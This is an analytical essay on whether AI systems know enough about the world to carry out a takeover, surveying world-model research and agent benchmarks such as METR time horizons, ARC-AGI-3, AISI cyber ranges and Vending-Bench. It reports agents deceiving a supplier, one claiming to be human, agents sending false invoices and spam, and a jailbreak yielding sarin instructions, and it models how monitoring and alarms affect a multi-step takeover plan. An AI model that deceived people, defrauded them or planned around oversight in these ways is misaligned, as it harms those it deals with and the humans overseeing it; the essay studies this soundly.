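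The need for experiments limits even an AI that keeps learning. A thousand copies can run a thousand tests at once, but if each test takes three months, they all have to wait three months for results. Physical tests also need materials and usually human helpers. To defend premise 3 against an AI that keeps learning, a sceptic therefore has to show that the AI's plan depends on physical skills, guarded secrets or experimental results that it could not obtain in time. Inventing a new weapon would probably require all three, but breaking into poorly defended computers might not require any.

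## Whether language models form coherent models of the world

Premise 4 holds that the architecture of current AI systems prevents them from putting together the information they have. A system with this problem couldn't use the information a plan needed, even if it had all of it. The dispute is mostly about LLMs and the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all LLMs use.

### Missing models, missing foresight, or fragments

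*Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (Marcus, 2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some set of things in some part of the world. In his view, an ant has one because it tracks its position as it wanders and can then walk straight home, and an ordinary chess program has one because it stores the piece on each square and updates the record after each move. Nobody can identify such a record inside an LLM, and Marcus thinks LLMs never form an adequate world model on their own.

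His main evidence is chess. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, so an LLM can get through the opening by repeating games from its training data. By the middle of the game there are billions, and LLMs start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly stated to Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a game one of his readers sent him, it attempted that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, to attempt illegal moves after four and six moves.

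The problem remained the following summer. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, the blogger jonathan (2026) wrote that LLMs were barely at novice level on the chess test ChessBench. The post's LLM-written summary attributes their illegal moves to failing to keep track of the board. This is plausible, but an illegal move alone can't confirm it, because a player may know where every piece stands and still forget to check whether a pawn is free to move.

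Marcus's definition also requires more than a dangerous plan would. In a note to his essay, he acknowledges that Google DeepMind's theorem about competent agents uses a different definition, under which a world model only has to predict the next state. He doubts that such a model is enough for AGI. But lacking a database of a company's staff does not make a system safer if it can correctly predict how the company will respond to a break-in.

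Marcus does think that LLMs can cause harm. He cites a researcher who got Claude to explain how to make the nerve agent sarin, although Claude's instructions forbade this, and argues that a system without a stable model of the world can't reliably follow its safety rules. His essay therefore supports premise 4 but not the conclusion that sceptics draw from it.

LeCun objects that intelligent behaviour requires imagining what each possible action would lead to and choosing the best one, and that predicting text doesn't teach a system to do this. He thinks text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and touching things. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as there is in the text used to train the largest LLMs.

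In a 2022 interview, LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly. Text may teach more than LeCun expected. Zhu points out that guessing the next words can give a model practice in predicting what happens next, choosing an action, or inferring which action caused a result. Still, answering a question about a table is much easier than predicting a falling cup's motion well enough to catch it.

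David Manheim takes a middle position in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, an essay from the time of GPT-3.5. He thinks that LLMs contain many implicit models, as people do. Physics applies to restaurants, but people choose one by reading reviews because that is more useful than simulating its atoms. A physics student in an exam must similarly decide which equation fits the question and which of the given numbers to ignore. According to Manheim, LLMs also switch between models, but incoherently. A reply under the essay, apparently his, describes what they have as "a bunch of fragments." He compares LLMs to improvising actors, who keep the scene going whether or not they know the facts. For example, he suspects that an LLM asked for the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books, has no clear boundary between its models of fantasy and reality.

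One reader objected that GPT-3.5 had described the bludger as fictional, and blamed LLMs' false statements on training that rewards guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* argues that people themselves have messy habits of thought that only approximate a world model when they work well. If so, people and LLMs differ in how coherent their models are, which researchers can try to measure.

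### Reading a board position from a network

Researchers can look for a world model in a network by examining its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The best-known early study used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the line to their own colour. One move can therefore change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the resulting position.

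In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from millions of Othello games in which every move was a random legal one. The network learned to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or any information about the board.

The researchers then trained a probe, a much smaller network, to work out from the activations which squares were black, white or empty. It was wrong about roughly 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when they used an untrained network instead. The trained network's activations therefore contained the board position.

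A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers stopped a game partway, changed the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and let the network continue. It then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even where no legal game could have led to that board, so it had been using the position to choose its moves.

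Others have since strengthened this result. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that a simpler probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

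Marcus calls the Othello result the only solid one of its kind he has seen, and he wrote in 2025 that he knew of none for a more complicated game. But Adam Karvonen had reported one for chess in 2024. He trained a transformer on records of games and read the board from its activations. A transformer can evidently represent a chessboard, so ChatGPT's illegal moves don't come from a basic inability of the architecture. ChatGPT may make them because little of an ordinary LLM's training rewards keeping track of a board.

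Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed a general-purpose LLM, Llama-2, for places and dates. They ran thousands of names through it and recorded the activations at the end of each name. If the table *A* has a row of activations for each name, and the table *Y* has the true latitude and longitude, the probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

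The first term is the probe's squared error, and the second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the locations of places around the world, but it did much worse within New York City. The model had learned a rough map of the world from text alone. Such a map is factual knowledge, however, and a system can have it without being able to predict what would happen if someone closed a border.

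Outsiders can't probe the internals of most commercial models because the companies don't release the weights. In 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found a representation of Texas in its activations. After they replaced it with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This resembles the Othello intervention, but in a model the public was using.

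The same study found evidence of the fragmented knowledge Manheim describes. Claude added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Its explanation and its actual method came from different parts of its knowledge, much like ChatGPT's explanation of the queen and its illegal move.

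In July 2026 Anthropic described a shared workspace of representations that a model can put into words. This could make a model more coherent, because different computations could draw on the same content. But it would not guarantee coherence, since a model may also do much of its work, such as adding numbers, with representations it can't put into words.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence through the models' behaviour. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, without giving them a map. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to simulate traffic, and a third from random walks.

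Checking whether each move is legal is a weak test of a system's knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. Measuring a system's knowledge requires testing it on longer sequences of moves.

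Their own test relies on the fact that a driver's options at a corner don't depend on the route taken to get there. If a network has a coherent map, then for a given destination it should allow the same onward routes however the taxi reached the corner. When two taxis are at different corners, some onward route is possible for only one of them, and the network should allow that route only for that taxi.

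The researchers also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one and let the network continue from there. The destination always remained reachable.

| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random wandering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
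| Same corner treated alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Differences between corners recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 50% chance | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The network trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual measures. It found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, and a probe could usually read the taxi's location from its activations. But when two routes led to the same corner, the network treated them alike only a tenth of the time, so a successful probe does not show that a network uses location information consistently. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes produced by the network trained on random walks, which did best on their tests. The map had streets running in impossible directions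 and flyovers across other streets. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

The network trained on shortest routes usually failed to complete a trip after a single detour. When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of trips failed. That is about the share of trips that would include a detour, since the training routes averaged about 40 steps. Shortest routes contain no detours, so the network had no examples of recovering from one.

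The table supports premise 4 less than it may seem to. The networks in its last two columns had the same architecture and the same size, 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, but the better one was trained on a larger and more varied set of data. It handled almost any detour. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly. These failures are therefore mostly evidence about the effects of training data, and they support premise 3.

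LLMs did poorly on a similar test with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight LLMs tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did so 53% of the time. The test is strict, because an LLM fails if it accepts a statement after one set of clues and rejects it after the other, even when that inconsistency wouldn't affect its final answer.

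### From orbits to gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those orbits by the force of gravity, and his laws also applied to problems unrelated to planets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learns to predict orbits as Kepler did also learns Newton's laws.

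Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system and having it predict the rest. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, those few examples should have been enough, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

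In a larger version, they searched for the formula that best matched the network's forces. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. With a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

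The researchers' work on Othello suggests an explanation. When they trained networks to draw the board, the networks often drew it wrongly, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had learned as much about the board as their original task required. Similarly, a network that only has to continue an orbit can do so without working out any forces.

One of their experiments suggests that architecture matters. They trained several kinds of network to keep track of a position on a line of five places, and all learned to make only legal moves. On new tasks, however, the transformer showed a real but partial weakness. It was less likely than the others to treat two histories alike when both led to the same place. It scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect, while an older design called an LSTM, which updates a running memory at every step, scored 0.78.

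They also ran a small test on three leading LLMs of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the LLMs received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes", so the LLMs had to infer what the numbers represented. The results suggest that the LLMs didn't use Newton's law unprompted, but are little evidence of whether they could apply it when told to.

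Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, without any built-in information that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. It learned this ordering only roughly, so it couldn't compute distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. The new network represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did, and probes could recover the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly.

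To get the network to learn Newton's laws, researchers let it see only the last two positions, which is all those laws require here. Its activations then matched the gravitational force almost exactly. The network that fitted ellipses had a shallower model but made better long-range predictions, because it drew on many past positions and noise affected it less.

Liu and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can represent the force, which counts against the strongest version of premise 4. But they made the problem easier by giving every planet a sun of the same mass, and they looked for the force with a probe instead of repeating the 2025 test on a new task. They also already knew the answer and chose the two-position limit to suit it. Researchers studying an unknown law would not know which limit to impose.

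### Models that learn from video and action

Some developers train world models separately instead of relying on one to emerge from training on text. Zhu distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as the next frames of a video, from models that predict a compressed description of the scene. LeCun favours the compressed kind because it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. Such models can learn how scenes usually change from ordinary video, and what actions do from recordings labelled with a robot's movements.

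V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, it receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then repeats the process with a new camera image. Robot arms controlled this way picked up and moved new objects in unfamiliar laboratories in 65% to 80% of attempts. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a video world that a user can walk around in and that stays consistent for a few minutes.

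These systems have the kind of foresight that LeCun says LLMs lack, but only for short physical tasks. As of October 2026, Zhu lists high-level reasoning, transfer between robot bodies, and the evaluation of world models for decision-making among open problems.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that an AI needs to model the social and mental worlds as well as the physical world, because the consequences of its actions depend at least as much on people as on physical things. This includes modeling common ground, the knowledge that people in a conversation share. If Ana texts a friend "same place as last time", the friend will understand her only if both remember the same café. Worden says that LLMs have no stable representation of common ground.

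This gap would matter more for a takeover than ignorance of how cups fall, because the plan would depend on how people respond. LLMs also have an advantage over video models here, because they learn from an enormous record of people talking, arguing and deceiving one another. Worden relies on the more general claim that neural networks are unreliable because nobody can form a simple enough theory of how they work, and he doesn't measure how well LLMs predict people.

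Worden compares a neural network to a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it got those 120 answers right. That is a good reason not to certify the device as safe. But the table may still be correct, and a plan that used it would then succeed even if no one could prove the table correct. Worden wants reliability that engineers can demonstrate, whereas premise 4 requires that current systems be too inaccurate for a dangerous plan.

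Developers can also combine the two kinds of model. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, give the example of an LLM agent that predicts a door will open, doesn't check, and keeps planning as if it were open. They paired an LLM planner with a small network trained on the actual effects of actions in a given environment. The small network predicts the results of the most promising and the riskiest actions. If its prediction differs sharply from the LLM's, the LLM has to reconsider before acting.

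On tasks such as ordering the steps of a workflow or repairing a chain of failures, the combination succeeded 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an LLM agent that could revise its plans. The evidence is preliminary because Song and Cai used a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, instead of a live LLM. The small network also learned from perfect records of the environment, which would be hard to obtain for a company or a government.

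A hybrid doesn't need a trained world model. An LLM that can run programs can keep a chess position in an ordinary chess program, which is the kind of explicit record Marcus asks for. He considers such tools only a partial workaround, and they do work best where someone can write down the rules, as in chess or accounting. People's behaviour has no such rules, but an agent can keep notes on people and correct those notes as it learns more.

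### Incoherent models and dangerous plans

Suppose two getaway drivers use different Manhattan networks, one trained on shortest routes and the other on wandering. If nobody chases them, the first driver has the better guide, even though that network's map is incoherent. If the police close roads, the first driver will probably get lost at the first closure, while the second will nearly always find a way through, even though the second network treats the same corner differently half the time.

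An incoherent model of the world doesn't always make a system fail. A language model may contradict itself about chess and Harry Potter but still be accurate about the software on the one server that a dangerous plan depends on.

Good performance on familiar cases is an equally weak guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. The network that produced perfect-looking routes couldn't handle one wrong turn, and the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly had not learned how gravity works. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where Mars will be next year. But sending a spacecraft there requires knowing how firing its engines will change its path, and an ellipse fitted to its past path can't be used to predict that.

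An AI's opponents would deliberately create unfamiliar cases, and if they knew its weaknesses, they could choose the cases most likely to cause errors. In another version of the taxi test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's turns with the legal turns it rated least likely. With a 75% chance of such a detour at each turn, the network trained on random walks completed 51% of its trips, compared with 74% when the detours were random.

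Unlike the taxi networks, which could not consult a map, an LLM agent that meets a closed road can look for another route. Its chances of success depend on how well it can build a new model during the task, as the unfamiliar games of the ARC-AGI-3 test require, and on how much time its opponents give it.

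## What agents' performance shows about their knowledge

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that performs well enough on varied tasks must know how its environment behaves, so agents' performance is evidence of what they know. Four features of a setting weaken this evidence because they let an agent do well even if it starts out knowing little: quick feedback, retries with little penalty for failure, instructions that contain all the necessary information, and no opponent who adapts to what the agent does. Most tests of AI agents have at least two of these features, whereas a takeover would have few of them at its most important steps.

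### Learning the rules by playing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based video games without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and guess what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the organisation ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. By September the best comparable score was 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports for OpenAI's newest model at the time.

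The same page gives GPT-6 Astra a second score of 99.9%, obtained with a different harness, the program that passes information between a model and the game. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7% score, treats every company's model alike, and a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which produced the 99.9% score, uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%. Many reports, including one by the news site TNW, compared 7.8% with 99.9% instead, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges.

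With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The model and the games were the same, so most of the points it lost with the Standard harness were due to limits on what it could remember between moves, and it was evidently able to work out the rules.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand. In a separate trial where testers let it run programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game with guards, added models of the combat rules and the guards'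 patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. That is close to the persistent, updatable record that Marcus thinks LLMs never form on their own.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that current systems cannot form a model of anything new, but the games are simple. ARC Prize notes that their mechanics are closed-ended and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Practice may also explain some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warns that developers' training data can come to target a benchmark directly. A model cannot memorise the scored games, because they are kept from the public, but it may have practised on similar ones.

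Counting actions also reveals little about how a player found the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, which researchers can compare with models' records of the same games.

### Longer tasks, and the sixteen-hour limit

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

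P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an *h* of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR estimated at its release that its 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.8. If the curve held at the extremes, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. But a plan with many steps that allow no retry needs reliability of around 99%, and the much longer 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent has it.

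An agent with an 80% success rate can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64. The agent's failures therefore depend largely on the task, as one would expect if it lacked particular skills or knowledge. Retries wouldn't help much with the tasks it always fails. But an agent that could tell which tasks it always completes could build a plan mostly out of those, so calibration matters here too.

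METR warns that estimates of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning in May 2026 along with its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time, but the tasks in its original collection took people at most 16 hours. Once an agent completes nearly all of the longest tasks, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100 hours.

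The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem with its cybersecurity tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, found that agents' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI calculates from METR's later results that they have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. So agents are getting better at keeping errors from accumulating in a long plan.

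Still, METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, because the instructions are complete and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed greatly between areas.

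Two tests from November 2026 come closer to office work. Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis based the 200 tasks of the MKA test on real jobs that take a specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the agent has to compare the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and find doors and windows that don't match. According to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish report on the test, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder grading criteria. This figure is an average over requirements, not the share of projects the model finished.

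The research company SemiAnalysis made its test, GDPx, harder by hiding the relevant information. In one finance task, the agent has to find the facts about a company purchase in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model passed 12% overall, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis argues that older tests were easier because the instructions contained every detail. An agent that can do eight hours of well-specified programming may therefore fail at eight hours of work in an unfamiliar office, where most of the job is working out which information is relevant.

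### A network without defenders

AISI has also built cyber ranges, simulated company networks on which an agent can carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires an attack of 32 steps across many computers. AISI built it because isolated puzzles, even hard ones, do not test whether an agent can link dozens of steps. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

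Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. But even a rate near 26% would be hard to explain if the agent understood networks poorly. Without retries, an agent would need to get about 98.4% of its steps right to complete all 32 steps in six attempts out of ten.

Mythos could retry after failures without penalty, because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. It also started with access to the network. The figures from the prisoner's escape illustrate how much penalties for failure could matter. If each step of a 32-step plan has a 95% chance of success, nine in ten failures are noticed, and each step can be retried once, the plan works about 79% of the time. If half of the noticed failures set off an alarm that ends the attempt, the success rate falls to about 40%.

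Success on a range without defenders is therefore good evidence that an agent knows how networks behave and can find its way through one it hasn't seen, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the agent can predict what a security team will do. AISI says that it is adding active defences to its tests. In July 2026, agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so they can sometimes succeed even when there are some defenders.

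### Shops and start-ups

Running a business requires knowledge of suppliers, customers and prices that nobody provides in advance. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, simulates this in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business.

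On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would bring in about $63,000, roughly four times as much, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An ordinary shopkeeper, though, might earn far less than that estimate.

The rankings also differ from those for factual knowledge, and newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 an average of only $5,422, although it had answered more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5 earned twice as much as Fable and more than the newer Opus 5.5.

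Some of the agents' dishonesty shows an understanding of how suppliers respond. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. But these suppliers were simulated, and a real wholesaler might know what its rivals charge.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tried the same kind of task in the real world, with an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In early 2025 it lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer and let staff talk it into selling metal cubes at a loss. That December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The shop now rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most effective changes was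 making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before it replied to a customer.

Claudius handled good-faith customers well but remained easy to trick. A member of staff persuaded it, without evidence, that his colleagues had voted for a certain name for the new chief executive, and it announced that a human employee had won the job. Claudius and its chief executive also agreed to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, then backed out when somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that two agents with $1,000 in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

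In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a shop, and Luna hired two human employees. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they wanted to learn what the agent could handle. Within two weeks, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported muddled work schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a newspaper's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

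Agents that had to invent their own business did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and another sent spam to about 780 job seekers. Almost all of them set themselves to pause for most of the time.

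The newest results, from early December 2026, come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which covers fifteen real businesses, five for each of three AI companies' models:

| Models from | Sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen agents lost money. The OpenAI agents lost the least but sold nothing, so a small loss in this test does not show business sense. The result is also hard to interpret because of the time limit, which was 77 hours according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries. Few human founders would make a profit in three days, and unless people do the same task, nobody can say how much of the failure comes from a lack of knowledge.

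### Forecasts and research questions

Forecasting tournaments allow a comparison between AI models and people. Entrants estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, such as a government falling by June, so neither people nor models can look up the answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

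In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better, compared with 0.101 for the best LLM. It projected from the trend that LLMs would catch up around November 2026, give or take a year. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus forecasting competition.

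These results are better evidence of general world knowledge than results from running a shop, because a forecaster gets no feedback in time to correct an answer. They suggest that by late 2025 the best systems judged public events better than most people who enter such contests. But tournament questions cover topics that many people follow and write about. A conspirator would need to forecast how a particular guard or official will react, and much less public information exists about that.

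Research tests a different kind of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, but the split makes sense. If a program crashes, the agent finds out at once and can fix it, but the computer reports no error when an experiment answers the wrong question or a conclusion goes further than the data allow.

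OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates that count these assisted tasks overstate what the system can do alone. They also don't show whether people supplied missing knowledge or only brief prompting.

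### Which settings resemble a takeover

The settings differ in the four features as follows:

| Setting | Quick feedback | Cheap retries | Complete information | Opponent who adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Yes | Yes | Nearly | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Mostly | No, hidden rules | No |
| AISI's network ranges | Yes | Yes | No, unknown network | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Within days | Partly | No | Suppliers who bargain |
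| Real shops and start-ups | Often slow | Few | No | Some customers |
| Forecasting tournaments | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Open-ended research | For code, not conclusions | For most experiments | No | No |
| Takeover | At some steps | Few at decisive steps | No | Yes |

Agents score highest in the top three rows. Incomplete information alone does not prevent them from doing well, since both ARC-AGI-3 and the network ranges require an agent to discover what it needs. They struggle more where discovery is slow or mistakes cost money. But the tests differ in difficulty and in how they measure success, so we can conclude little from comparing a score of 62.7% on one with a loss of $203 on another.

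It is more revealing to change one feature while the rest of the task stays nearly the same. Andon Labs does this in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location:

| Model | Alone | With rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Some of this fall happens because the agents share the same customers, which would cost even perfectly informed agents money. Ordinary competition evidently doesn't cause these agents to collapse. Anthropic's staff did far more damage to Claudius because they were looking for its weak points, and people resisting a takeover would look for weak points too.

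The plans in premise 1 would combine several of these settings. Writing software would resemble METR's tasks, and breaking into computers would resemble AISI's ranges with defenders added. Raising money and recruiting helpers would be more like the shops, and a decisive step that can't be retried would depend on a forecast. An agent could be very good at writing software and still fail to recruit anyone.

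A planner can also choose steps that suit its strengths. An agent that knew it was good with computers and poor with customers might steal money instead of opening a shop, so its worst result does not limit the whole plan.

### Success without knowledge, and errors without ignorance

When an agent can retry without penalty, a high score may reflect what it learned during the task rather than what it knew beforehand. Mythos may have learned much of what it knew about the simulated network during the attack. If so, its record would be a misleading guide to how well it would do at a step that allows only one attempt.

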